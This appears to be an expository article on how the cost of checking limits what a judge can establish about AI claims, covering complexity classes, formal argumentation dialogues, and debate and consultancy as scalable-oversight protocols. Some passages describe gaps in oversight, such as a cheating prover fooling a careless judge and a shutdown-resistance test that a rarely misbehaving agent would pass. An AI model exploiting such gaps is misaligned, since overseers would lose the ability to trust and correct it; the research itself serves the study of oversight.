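# How the cost of checking limits what a judge can establish about an AI's claims in dialogue

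## Checking a claim and what it costs

Verification cost is the work a person or program must do to check a claim, and it varies enormously between claims. One multiplication is enough to check that 1,022,117 is the product of 1,009 and 1,013, although finding those factors by trial division would mean trying 168 smaller primes first. It takes far more work to establish that a hospital's staff rota has no conflicts if the rota must meet 2,000 requirements, such as nobody working two shifts at once and every ward having a nurse at night. One broken requirement refutes the claim, but establishing it means checking all 2,000, because a few random checks would expose a rota full of conflicts but would probably miss a single one.

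People now ask AI systems for work that they could not do themselves or lack the resources to do twice. To decide whether to believe the result, they may question the system that produced it or hear a second system argue against it. What they can establish depends on how much work each check takes and how many checks they have time for. Researchers in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that measures how much work problems require, have studied an idealised version of this situation since the 1980s, and much of the research on checking AI systems uses their terms.

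### Judges, provers and oracles

The judge, usually called the "verifier" in mathematical papers, is the limited party that must accept or reject a claim. The prover is the stronger party that argues for the claim, and the judge has no reason to trust it. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) require any proof conducted as a conversation between them to have two properties. Completeness means that an honest prover convinces the judge of a true claim. Soundness means that no cheating prover convinces the judge of a false one, except with small probability. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a judge who accepts everything has perfect completeness and one who rejects everything has perfect soundness. In their protocol, a cheating prover succeeds with probability at most 1/3. Running such a protocol 26 times with fresh randomness, and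 accepting only if every run ends in acceptance, reduces that probability to below one in two trillion.

Both guarantees assume that the judge follows a fixed procedure without error. If a tired reader skims one of the checks or gives way to a confident tone, soundness is weaker than in the theorem, and the theorem doesn't show how much weaker.

An oracle is a source of answers whose inner workings nobody in the conversation can inspect. Guan and colleagues use oracles to represent human judgement and external databases, and they count each use as one oracle query. Oracles limit what the classical theory can offer, because several famous theorems about interactive proofs (conversations in which a judge questions a prover and then accepts or rejects) do not "relativize", meaning that they do not stay true whatever oracle one adds. Lance Fortnow's *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational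 Complexity, describes a recent example. Every yes-or-no question that a quantum computer can answer quickly has an interactive proof, yet Adam Bouland and colleagues constructed an oracle that, when added, leaves some such questions without one. Guan and colleagues note that efficient checking is impossible for arbitrary computations that consult an oracle, so their protocol covers only a restricted kind. We therefore cannot assume that a bound proved for a judge who sees the whole computation also holds for a judge whose evidence is human opinion.

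### The classes of claims, from P to NEXP

Complexity theory sorts claims by how fast the work of checking them grows with the length $n$ of the claim's description. By convention, the work is feasible if it takes polynomial time, meaning the number of steps stays below a fixed power of $n$. For $n = 100$, $n^3$ is a million, while $2^n$ has 31 digits.

P contains the claims that a judge can decide in polynomial time without a prover. For example, the judge can decide "This rota has no conflicts" by checking the rota against the list of requirements.

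NP is the class of claims that, when true, have a short certificate that a judge can check in polynomial time. For the claim "A conflict-free rota exists for this staff", the certificate is the rota itself. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives another example, in which someone at Meta must find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, but a judge who is given the names only has to look up 44,850 pairs.

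coNP contains the opposite claims, such as "no conflict-free rota exists". A single good rota would refute this one. Sometimes a short argument confirms it (ten wards need a nurse tonight and the hospital has nine), but nobody knows a kind of short certificate that works in every case, and the judge may have to search through the possible rotas.

MA, named after Merlin and Arthur, resembles NP except that the judge may use random numbers to test the prover's one message and accept a small chance of error. An example is the claim that a formula with a million additions and multiplications has an equivalent with only a thousand. The prover writes out the short formula, and the judge puts the same large random numbers into both and compares the results. If the formulas are not equivalent, the results will almost always differ.

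The polynomial hierarchy covers claims that alternate between "there is" and "for every" a fixed number of times. One example is the claim that there is a rota the manager could repair no matter which tenth of the nurses fell ill. To be convinced, the judge would want to see the rota, then the worst group of absences a capable opponent could name, then the repair.

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. The number of alternations in a PSPACE claim may grow with the length of the description. An example is "The manager can keep the rota free of conflicts all year, whatever absences each morning brings." A game in which one player names each day's absences and the other responds to them would convince a judge if both played perfectly.

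NEXP contains claims whose certificates may be exponentially long. For example, a short program might describe a rota of $2^{100}$ shifts, and the claim is that staff can be assigned to them without conflicts. No judge could read the whole assignment, so the judge would need spot checks and some way to stop the prover from making up each answer after seeing the question.

### When checking is easier than finding

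"Checking is easier than finding" is a common reason for optimism about judging strong AI systems. For NP claims, checking is easy by definition, because a claim is in NP only if its certificate can be checked quickly. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, give the example that verifying a reported bug in a program is easier than finding one. Here the bug is a certificate for the claim "this program is faulty".

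The opposite claim, "this program has no bugs", has no such certificate in general. When a critic raises no valid criticism, the judge learns about the program only if the critic would have found a bug had there been one. Otherwise, the judge learns only about the critic. Every claim in coNP would have a short certificate if NP and coNP were the same class, which most theorists doubt but nobody has ruled out. For claims further up the complexity hierarchy, in PSPACE, following the prover's reasoning may take the judge about as much work as producing it.

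Some research on AI critics deliberately uses tasks in which a critique is easier to evaluate than the answer. Saunders and colleagues chose some synthetic tasks partly for this reason, including 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a formula made of clauses, each joining up to three true-or-false variables or their negations with "or", and the model must find values that make every clause true. A critique of a wrong answer names one clause that the values fail to satisfy, which a judge can check at a glance. This leaves open whether critiques of a legal opinion or a research plan are also easier to evaluate than the work itself.

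### Steps, queries and hours

Later results count the cost of checking in three different units, and a protocol can be cheap in one and ruinous in another.

The work of checking a claim is usually measured in computing steps. A program can do the 44,850 lookups for the group of friends in a fraction of a second, but a person who spent one second on each pair would need about twelve and a half hours. So even a check with a polynomial bound on its steps can take too long for a human judge.

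The second unit is the number of times the judge queries an oracle. Guan and colleagues mention an AI trained to answer questions from a dataset as large as the web, where a good check would consult the dataset only a few times. They bound the judge's running time and its oracle queries separately, since a judge may have plenty of computing power but be able to make only a few queries.

The third resource that checking uses is human time. Guan and colleagues describe an AI that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and answers yes or no for each law the company may have broken. An expert could check the output by reading everything, but that seems an unreasonable amount of work for one training label. The computing is very cheap, and nearly all of the expense is the expert's time. A count of queries doesn't translate directly into hours, since forty database queries take a moment,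 while forty questions to a lawyer at fifteen minutes each take ten hours. Theorems normally bound steps and queries, so hours have to be measured.

### What is proved and what is assumed

Researchers have proved that P is contained in NP, NP in MA, MA in the polynomial hierarchy, the hierarchy in PSPACE, and PSPACE in NEXP. They have also proved that the hierarchy contains coNP and that NP and NEXP differ. Much of what people believe about which of the classes in between differ is conjecture.

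The best-known open question is P versus NP, which is whether a judge can quickly decide, without help, every claim that has a certificate it could check quickly. On 3 December 2026, Fortnow called this the biggest open problem in mathematics and told readers of Computational Complexity not to expect AI to settle it soon. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Gasarch gives the usual grounds for believing that P and NP differ, though not as proof. Many people have tried and failed to find a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem (one of the hardest in NP, such as 3-SAT), and a single success would make every problem in NP easy.

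Some theorists estimate the probability that P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, puts it at 96%. He had lowered his estimate from 97% to 95% in October, then raised it by a point on 23 November, when Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a version of the question that concerns formulas built from additions and multiplications.

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis caused the October drop. Trying every assignment for a 3-SAT formula with $n$ variables takes about $2^n$ steps. Better methods had lowered the base of that exponential, and in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that no method could do more than lower the base. Under their hypothesis, every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case, for some constant $c > 0$. Many results on the hardness of other problems assumed this.

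The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is false. OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes it on 26 October 2026. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time, up to a polynomial factor, as $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, so the exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reached the same conclusion independently; an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both proofs have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary 18-page proof a month later.

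The hardness results that rested on the hypothesis have lost their support, though Fortnow points out that this does not make them false. One of them held that trying every group of $k$ people is essentially the best way to find $k$ mutual friends among $n$ people. That question is open again. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many others survive in a slightly weaker form if one assumes the older Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990. Where the refuted hypothesis excluded any running time of $2^{o(n)}$, the older one typically excludes $2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}}$ for every constant $\varepsilon > 0$. The older hypothesis is also unproved.

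Only some problems get faster algorithms as a result. According to Computational Complexity, the travelling salesman problem gains nothing because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) finds a similar obstacle for several problems whose solutions must form a connected network.

The refutation of ETH changes nothing for a judge who has a certificate, since checking a 3-SAT assignment still takes one pass through the clauses. It concerns a judge who has no prover. Fortnow reports Bernardo Subercaseaux's observation that if a certificate takes $T$ steps to check, the claim can be decided without one in somewhat fewer than $2^T$ steps. This doesn't help at practical sizes. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the version of OpenAI's algorithm with the best proved bound is plain exhaustive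 search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. For formulas with as many clauses as variables, Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, lowered the size above which Anthropic's method is faster from about $2^{33858}$ clauses to about $2^{420}$, which is still far more than the roughly $2^{266}$ atoms in the observable universe.

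This may affect cryptography sooner. The soundness of the proof systems that blockchains use depends on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. Guan and colleagues cite work that uses the refutation to derive a subexponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm, a problem whose difficulty much encryption relies on. They take this as a reason to design checks for AI that don't need cryptography.

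### Scalable oversight, debate and consultancy

Scalable oversight is the problem of giving accurate feedback to AI systems on tasks that people find hard to evaluate. The usual proposal is to let other AI systems help with the evaluation. Saunders and colleagues point out that this assumes judging the help is simpler than judging the original task.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei published one such proposal, debate, in 2018. Two AI systems defend different answers in front of a judge, and each tries to expose the other's errors, so the judge needs to read only the few points in dispute. With ideal players, this works for every claim in PSPACE, including the year-long game over the rota. Guan and colleagues stress that it assumes one of the two debaters argues for the truth.

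In consultancy, one AI system argues for an answer, and the judge questions it and then decides. No opposing system points out errors, so if the answer is wrong, the judge has to find the faulty step by asking questions.

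## When an argument counts as demonstrable in a formal dialogue

To calculate how much checking a debate requires of its judge, we first need to specify which statements the debaters may make and what it takes to check each one. Models of formal dialogue do this explicitly. They define who speaks when and which arguments answer which, and some include a procedure for checking every argument.

### A rulebook with a check for every argument

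*Culture-Based Explainable Human-Agent Deconfliction* (Raymond, Gunes and Prorok, 2019) models disputes in which people and machines under the same rules want the same thing, such as a stretch of road. It builds on abstract argumentation, a theory that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. In this theory, arguments are points in a graph, and an arrow from one to another means that the first attacks the second. The shared rules, which the paper calls a culture, form a graph of this kind. Some of its arguments are propositions, or requests for the disputed resource, such as "I have right of way".

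The arrows encode the priorities. Suppose "I am an ambulance" and "I am a fire engine" both attack "I have right of way". If "I am an ambulance" also attacks "I am a fire engine", ambulances have priority. Reversing that last arrow gives fire engines priority.

A dialogue starts when one party, the proponent, puts forward a proposition. The two parties then take turns, and each move must attack the previous one. Neither party may repeat a move, use an argument that attacks itself, or use one that an earlier move attacks. A party with no legal reply loses, and the other gets the resource. If the rulebook has $n$ arguments and each turn uses one, the dialogue ends within $2n$ moves.

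The rulebook covers many situations, so the parties also need to know which arguments apply now. Each argument $\alpha$ has a verifier function $f_\alpha(c, z)$, which returns True or False for a speaker $c$ in a situation $z$. A move counts as verified only if the function returns True. Raymond and colleagues call an argument demonstrable if checking its correctness "admits a finite and computable decision procedure", and P-demonstrable if that decision problem is in P. In the computer game they built for a user study, one verifier function compares the ranks of two agents. Another checks whether the speaker has a task and the other agent has none, for a rule that overrides rank. Under this rule, an agent of rank 4 without a task has to make way for an agent of rank 2 with one.

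The result can depend on the protocol as well as on the rules. When two ambulances meet under the first rulebook, the one that asks for right of way loses, because the other replies "I am an ambulance" and no argument attacks that reply. When two ordinary cars meet, the one that asks wins, because the other has no valid reply.

### The vehicle that ran a red light

Raymond and colleagues illustrate the idea with a near-collision. Vehicle A is crossing a junction on green, and vehicle B, which has run a red light, is about to hit it. Most highway codes forbid crossing on red but exempt emergency vehicles. The graph for this case needs three arguments. "You crossed on a red light" attacks "I have right of way", and "I am an emergency vehicle" attacks "you crossed on a red light".

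B opens by claiming right of way. This needs no check, because a proposition is only a request and its verifier function always returns True. A replies that B crossed on red. Checking this means finding out what B's signal showed when B passed the stop line. A might infer the signal's color from its own green light or ask the signal controller.

B's only possible answer is that it is an emergency vehicle, and checking this could mean looking B up in a register. If the function returns True, nothing in the rulebook attacks B's answer, so A loses and gives way. If it returns False, B cannot give that answer, so the dialogue stops at A's reply and B is at fault.

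The dispute takes at most three moves and two real checks, both lookups. Each further exception in the rulebook can add more moves and checks. If the code exempted only emergency vehicles that were answering a call, A could reply that B was not on one, and someone would have to ask B's dispatcher.

### What "demonstrable" leaves open

The definition requires only that a finite procedure exists. If there are finitely many possible situations, as in a game on a fixed grid, a table with the right answer for each is such a procedure, even if nobody could fill it in. Every argument with a definite answer in each situation then counts as demonstrable.

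The definition of "demonstrable" puts no limit on how much computation a check may take. Suppose an ambulance comes up behind 100 vehicles in a narrow street, and each can pull over to the left or the right. They must meet 400 requirements, each involving three vehicles, such as that three particular lorries cannot all go left. The argument "this queue cannot clear a lane for me" is demonstrable because a computer could try all $2^{100}$ combinations. At a billion combinations a second, that would take about 40 trillion years. Good software solves many problems of this kind quickly, but nobody has a method known to be fast on all of them.

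Requiring arguments to be P-demonstrable rules out that kind of growth, but checking them can still take too long. Comparing every group of three among 10,000 road users means checking about 167 billion groups. At a billion groups a second, that takes nearly three minutes, while two cars approaching a junction have only seconds. Counting steps also leaves out time spent waiting for information. Looking up a vehicle counts as one step even if the register takes two seconds to respond.

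A more serious gap is that a "demonstrably true" argument need not be true, as Raymond and colleagues point out. They call an argument "demonstrably true" by a player if the verifier function returns True for that player, and the function tests the statement against the player's own knowledge of the situation. A retired ambulance whose onboard record still lists it as in service could therefore pass the check and win right of way at the junction.

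A rule that speakers use only arguments they have verified restrains only honest speakers, but soundness has to hold even against a prover that cheats. A judge who has no reason to trust the speaker would therefore have to rerun the verifier function on information from a source the speaker doesn't control. This is easy in the computer game because everyone can see every agent's rank and task. On a road, getting trustworthy information may take more effort than running the function.

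### Arguments that need a certificate

The blocked street example includes one argument of each harder type. "This queue can clear a lane for me" is NP-demonstrable because, if it is true, the ambulance can send a list with "left" or "right" for each of the 100 vehicles, and the judge can check the list against the 400 requirements. The puzzle is a 3-SAT problem, with a vehicle for each variable and a requirement for each clause.

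However, a verifier function as Raymond and colleagues define it takes only the speaker and the situation as inputs, so whoever runs it has to find the arrangement. For a limited judge, the function needs a third input, the speaker's list, which serves as a certificate. A result of False then shows only that the listed arrangement breaks a requirement, and another arrangement might still work.

The ambulance's argument "This queue cannot clear a lane for me" is coNP-demonstrable, so the useful certificate is one that the other side can give. A driver in the queue who has found a workable arrangement can refute the argument at once by presenting it. The ambulance may have no comparable certificate that the argument is true, just as someone who claims that no conflict-free rota exists may have none.

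The rulebook could be changed to let the ambulance assert, without any search, that the queue is stuck, and to let an opponent attack that claim by presenting an arrangement that works. This would make the judge's task manageable, because an arrangement takes little work to check, but the verdict would depend on whether an opponent finds one. If nobody in the queue presents an arrangement, the judge has learned something only if somebody would have found one if one existed. The same condition applies when an AI critic reports no bugs.

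### Which arguments survive

A proponent can win a dialogue even when the opponent could have defeated the claim. Suppose the opponent has two valid replies and the proponent can answer only one of them. Raymond and colleagues let the parties choose their moves freely, so the opponent may pick the reply that the proponent can answer, and lose. To find out whether the claim can withstand every valid reply, the judge has to consider the sequences of moves that the parties didn't choose.

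*Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) makes the same separation in LARA, a language for writing research claims, evidence and objections so that a program can check them. A program can certify that a score of 0.74 is higher than one of 0.71. If a critic then shows that the two scores came from tests that were not comparable, the inequality still holds, but it no longer supports the claim that one method is better. LARA therefore checks each argument first and then works out which ones survive the declared objections.

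The program uses grounded semantics, one of several rules for deciding which arguments to accept. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks and rejects whatever those arguments attack. It then accepts any argument if it has rejected all of that argument's attackers, rejects whatever the newly accepted arguments attack, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Two arguments that attack each other stay undecided if nothing else attacks them.

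Other semantics may allow several acceptable sets of arguments for the same graph. The judge can then ask whether an argument belongs to at least one of these sets (credulous acceptance) or to all of them (sceptical acceptance). Dunne and Wooldridge note in *Complexity of Abstract Argumentation* that the semantics distinguish views of what is acceptable without considering how to find it. *Design and Results of the Second International Competition on Computational Models* (2019) collects results on the complexity of answering these questions. In the table below, an admissible set has no internal attacks and attacks every outside argument that attacks it.

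| Semantics | Acceptable sets | Credulous acceptance | Sceptical acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Admissible sets that include every argument they defend | NP-complete | P-complete |
| Grounded | The smallest complete set | P-complete | P-complete |
| Preferred | Admissible sets that nobody can enlarge | NP-complete | $\Pi_2^P$-complete |
| Stable | Sets with no internal attacks that attack everything outside them | NP-complete | coNP-complete |

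Claims in the class $\Pi_2^P$, on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, have the form "for every X there is a Y". An argument belongs to every preferred set exactly when, for every admissible set, there is an admissible set that contains every member of that set and the argument. A judge who received a certificate for one admissible set would still have to consider all the others.

Much of the difficulty comes from requiring sets to defend themselves. Both questions are in P under naive semantics, which accepts the largest sets without internal attacks, whether or not they counter outside attacks, according to *Computing Repairs Under Functional and Inclusion Dependencies via Argumentation* (2023). A separate problem with stable semantics is that some graphs have no stable set. By convention, every argument in such a graph counts as sceptically accepted, including arguments that contradict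 one another.

These are worst cases over all possible graphs. Dvořák and Dunne, in *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*, find that most of the problems are hard in general but become easier for certain classes of graph. One class that fits a two-sided dispute well consists of graphs whose arguments fall into two camps, with no attacks within a camp. For these graphs, deciding either credulous or sceptical acceptance takes only polynomial time.

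He and Liu give bounds for grounded semantics. With $n$ arguments, their evaluator checks whether one argument attacks another at least $n^2$ and at most $n^3(1+n)$ times. For 100 arguments, that means between 10,000 and 101 million checks. He and Liu show that valid LARA programs can need many checks by constructing a family with $3k$ arguments that needs at least $k^4$, or about 1.2 million for 99 arguments. The bounds apply to this evaluator, and a different algorithm might need fewer checks. These numbers are small for a computer, but a person who followed the same procedure and spent ten seconds on each check would need about 28 hours for the minimum of 10,000.

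A more permissive semantics removes even that guarantee. He and Liu prove that credulous acceptance under complete semantics remains NP-complete even for graphs that a valid LARA program can produce. Their proof turns a 3-SAT formula with $v$ variables and $m$ clauses into a graph with $2v + m + 1$ arguments. The puzzle of the 100 vehicles becomes a dispute with 601 arguments, and deciding whether one of them is acceptable is as hard as solving the puzzle.

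### Arguing with limited resources

Arguments in a graph have no internal structure, but a judge usually needs to examine what they contain. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) uses deductive argumentation, in which an argument is a set of premises with a claim. The premises must entail the claim and be consistent with one another, and none may be superfluous. Simon Parsons, Michael Wooldridge and Leila Amgoud studied agents that exchange such arguments to persuade one another or to obtain information.

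Checking one such argument can be hard. In propositional logic, the speaker can show that the premises are consistent by giving one assignment of true and false that satisfies them all. To show that a premise is needed, the speaker can give an assignment under which the other premises hold and the claim fails. An argument with 20 premises therefore needs 21 assignments, each quick to check. Deciding whether the premises entail the claim is coNP-complete. The speaker can write out a derivation for the judge to follow line by line, but nobody knows a proof system in which derivations always stay short.

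In a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*, Castagna (2020) describes a version that Marcello D'Agostino and Sanjay Modgil proposed in 2018 for agents with limited resources. This version uses only a finite subset of the possible arguments and omits the checks for consistency and superfluous premises, which are infeasible for such agents. It still satisfies the rationality postulates, standard conditions meant to prevent absurd results such as accepting two contradictory conclusions.

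The other party takes the place of the checks. Besides premises and a conclusion, an argument may contain suppositions, which are premises that the arguer borrows from the opponent without endorsing them. Castagna gives the example of a prosecutor who asks a Mr Corleone about 20 million dollars in his account. Corleone says he inherited the money from his aunt Mary, who died a month ago. The prosecutor supposes this is true and produces records showing that Mary Corleone died three years ago. When Corleone says he meant a different aunt, Mary Rossi, the prosecutor supposes that too and reports that no official record of her exists.

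The judge gives up assurance about each argument taken alone. An argument may stand with contradictory premises until somebody points out the contradiction, and finding it can take more resources than the opponent has. The result also depends on which arguments the agents have constructed, so an objection that nobody had time to think of can't defeat an argument. Even if the subset of arguments is finite, it may be too large to go through.

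### How long it takes two parties to agree

The dialogue over the red light was short because both vehicles had the same rulebook and disagreed about little else. Parties who start with different beliefs may need a much longer exchange before their estimates match. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) considers $N$ agents, some human and some AI, who must agree on $M$ quantities. Each quantity depends on which of $D$ possible states the world is in. The agents agree when their expected values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ with probability greater than $1 - \delta$.

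*Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the work, describes such an exchange. Alice sends Rob, a robot, her current expected value. Rob knows what she would have sent in each state of the world, so he rules out the states in which she would have sent something else. He then sends back his own updated expected value, and Alice uses it to rule out states in the same way. Scott Aaronson proved in 2005 that if both began with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either learned anything privately, they need on the order of $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages, however many states there are.

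Nayebi drops the assumption that the agents share a prior, which is unlikely to hold for a person and an AI. With $N$ agents and $M$ questions, any protocol then needs on the order of $MN^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits in some cases, even if the agents have unlimited computing power. This is only a few bits for one judge, one AI and one question. The bound becomes large when there are many questions or many agents, since doubling the number of agents quadruples it.

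Agents with limited computing power also have to estimate one another's expectations. In Nayebi's protocol, they do this by sampling from one another's beliefs. The lower bound for these agents covers protocols that use a tree of such samples. If two priors differ by a distance $\nu$, the agents in some cases need on the order of $1/\nu$ samples before they can send the first message. Nayebi chooses priors with $\nu$ close to $e^{-D}$, where $D$ is the number of states, so the number of samples grows as $e^D$. With 50 states, it is about $5 \times 10^{21}$, which would take about 160 million years at a million samples a second.

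How much this should worry a judge depends on the question. Two priors that close together give almost the same expected value for any quantity between 0 and 1, at least before private information arrives. The agents need all those samples to find the one rare state where their priors differ. That makes it hard to rule out a rare disaster, but it matters little for deciding who goes first at a junction.

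For two agents with a common prior and very loose tolerances ($\varepsilon = \delta = 1/2$), the paper's bound on the number of sampling and evaluation calls is much larger, with about 19 trillion digits. This is an upper bound on what one protocol might use to imitate ideally rational agents, and a better protocol might need far fewer calls. None of these bounds concerns whether the agreed answer is correct, so a judge and an AI can reach agreement and both be wrong.

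### Transcripts that a program can replay

Some arguments have no finite checking procedure, so they fall outside the definition of "demonstrable". Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no such procedure can check, for every AI agent, the claim that it will never resist correction or shutdown. For any computer program, one can build an agent that misbehaves if the program eventually halts and otherwise does nothing. A procedure that worked for every agent would therefore determine whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

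The claim becomes checkable if it covers only a limited number of steps. Nayebi gives a randomised polynomial-time test for this case, but the test in the proof is weaker than the definition of safety, which requires the probability of misbehaviour to be zero. The test estimates how often the agent misbehaves and passes any agent with an estimate below one quarter. This works for an agent that does the same thing on every run, but an agent that misbehaved in one run out of a hundred would normally pass.

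The same paper sorts the transcripts of several scalable-oversight protocols by whether a program can check them. A set of valid transcripts is decidable if some program always stops and correctly determines whether a transcript is valid. It is merely enumerable if the program accepts every valid transcript but may run forever on a forged one. Nayebi classifies three protocols as decidable: debate, doubly-efficient debate (in which the debaters also have limited computing power), and amplification (in which AI helpers answer the sub-questions of a larger question). All three produce finite transcripts that a program can replay to the end.

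In prover–estimator debate, one AI breaks a claim into parts and another estimates how likely each part is to be true. This form of debate is only enumerable because Nayebi allows one query during the replay about whether some program halts. Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a "Cautious Scientist" AI, which keeps a finite record of how it updates its beliefs, is decidable without such queries and only enumerable with them. The classification therefore depends more on which queries the replay allows than on the form of the conversation.

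The same asymmetry holds for graphs with infinitely many arguments. *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) covers graphs in which each argument has finitely many attackers and a program can list those attackers. Grounded acceptance in these graphs is enumerable but not decidable. Every acceptable argument is accepted after some finite number of rounds, but a judge cannot always tell whether an argument that has not yet been accepted ever will be.

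Calling a set of transcripts decidable or enumerable doesn't specify how many steps it takes to check one. An amplification transcript in which every question splits into three, twenty times over, has about 3.5 billion questions at the bottom. Checking it is decidable, but a person who spent a minute on each of those questions would need more than 6,600 years. With a transcript from an enumerable set, a judge can avoid waiting forever by setting a time limit and rejecting whatever the program has not accepted by then. The procedure remains sound but is no longer complete, because the judge will also reject valid transcripts that take longer to check.

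## Proofs about debate when the debaters have unlimited computing power

A program that replays a debate can confirm that both sides kept to the rules, but the judge wants to know whether the winner was right. The first proofs that connect winning with being right idealise both the judge and the debaters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time program $H$ and puts no limit on what the two debaters, Alice and Bob, can compute.

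"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters advising a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of argument instead of covering everything that bears on the choice, such as the beaches or the summer weather. The judge relies on each debater to pick the strongest reply available.

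### What each further move adds

The difficulty of the questions the judge can settle depends on how many moves the rules allow. In the formulas below, $\exists$ means "there is" and $\forall$ means "for every". Alice chooses the values after $\exists$, since she needs only one that works. Bob chooses the values after $\forall$, since Alice's claim must hold for all of them.

| What the judge has | Claims the judge can decide | Class |
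|---|---|---|
| Only the question $q$ | $H(q)$ | P |
| A solution from one AI | $\exists x\; H(q,x)$ | NP |
| A proposal and one reply | $\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)$ | Level 2 of the polynomial hierarchy |
| $n$ alternating moves | $\exists x_1\forall x_2\cdots\; H(q,x_1,\ldots,x_n)$ | Level $n$ of the polynomial hierarchy |
| A full debate, with polynomially many moves | The same form, but longer questions allow more moves | PSPACE |
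| Answers from separate copies of a debater | Claims with certificates too long to read | NEXP |

Irving and colleagues match the first two rows with ways of training an AI. In supervised learning, people supply the right answers, which corresponds to P. In reinforcement learning, they only have to recognise a good answer, which corresponds to NP. In each further row, up to PSPACE, one AI can point out flaws in what the other has just said, including in its criticisms.

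### A game of three moves

Suppose a hospital ward needs a plan for tomorrow. Tonight the manager decides whether to book an agency nurse. In the morning the regular nurse either comes to work or calls in sick, and the manager then decides whether to call the reserve nurse. The agency nurse or the regular nurse must cover the morning, and the regular nurse or the reserve must cover the evening. The ward can't afford both the regular nurse and the reserve.

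Alice claims that the manager can meet all three requirements whatever the regular nurse does. If $x$, $y$ and $z$ stand for "agency nurse booked", "regular nurse comes" and "reserve called", her claim is

$$\exists x\,\forall y\,\exists z:\ (x \text{ or } y)\ \text{and}\ (y \text{ or } z)\ \text{and not}\ (y \text{ and } z).$$

Alice makes the manager's two choices and Bob decides whether the regular nurse comes. The game can go in eight ways:

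| Agency nurse booked (Alice) | Regular nurse comes (Bob) | Reserve called (Alice) | Requirement broken | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Budget | Bob |
| Yes | Yes | No | None | Alice |
| Yes | No | Yes | None | Alice |
| Yes | No | No | Evening | Bob |
| No | Yes | Yes | Budget | Bob |
| No | Yes | No | None | Alice |
| No | No | Yes | Morning | Bob |
| No | No | No | Morning and evening | Bob |

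Alice opens by booking the agency nurse. If Bob says that the regular nurse is sick, she calls the reserve and wins. If he says that the regular nurse is coming, she doesn't call the reserve and also wins. Her claim is therefore true, although she wins only three of the eight possible games. If she had opened without booking the agency nurse, Bob would have won by answering "sick", because nobody would have covered the morning.

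The order of the moves matters. If the manager has to decide about the reserve tonight as well, the claim becomes $\exists x\,\exists z\,\forall y$, with the same three requirements. This claim is false, because Bob can answer "comes" if Alice has called the reserve and "sick" if she hasn't.

In either version the judge reads three choices and checks three requirements. With 100 yes-or-no moves there would be $2^{100}$ possible games, but the judge would still read only one, which is 100 bits long. Alice couldn't give the judge her whole strategy as a certificate, because it would have to include a reply to each of the $2^{50}$ sequences of moves Bob might make.

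As in the rulebook dialogues, a careless reply can let the wrong side win. If Alice opens without the agency nurse and Bob answers "comes", she wins even though her opening should have lost. The guarantee holds only if both sides play perfectly. A judge who can't assume this can establish only what the transcript proves on its own, which covers at most the claims in NP, those with short certificates.

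### Why a full debate reaches PSPACE

Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which perfect play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. The proof takes one line because Ashok Chandra, Dexter Kozen and Larry Stockmeyer had already shown in 1981 that games of this kind decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Feigenbaum (1998), in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms*, describes their model as two players with unlimited computing power who argue for polynomially many rounds in front of a polynomial-time referee, which is essentially the same setup as debate. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, also trace the idea to the 1981 work.

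Such short games are enough because each round can halve the part of the computation in dispute. Suppose a computation runs for $2^{50}$ steps, about a quadrillion, and its memory fits on a page. Alice states what the memory contains at the end and at the halfway point. If the final contents are wrong, the mistake lies in the first half or the second, and Bob says which. Alice then states the contents at the middle of that half. After 50 rounds they disagree about a single step, and the judge checks it. Irving and colleagues note that this protocol works only for deterministic computations, in which each step has one correct outcome.

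Debates of this form can't decide problems outside PSPACE. A computer with polynomial memory could find out who wins with perfect play by working through every possible game one after another, keeping only the current one in memory.

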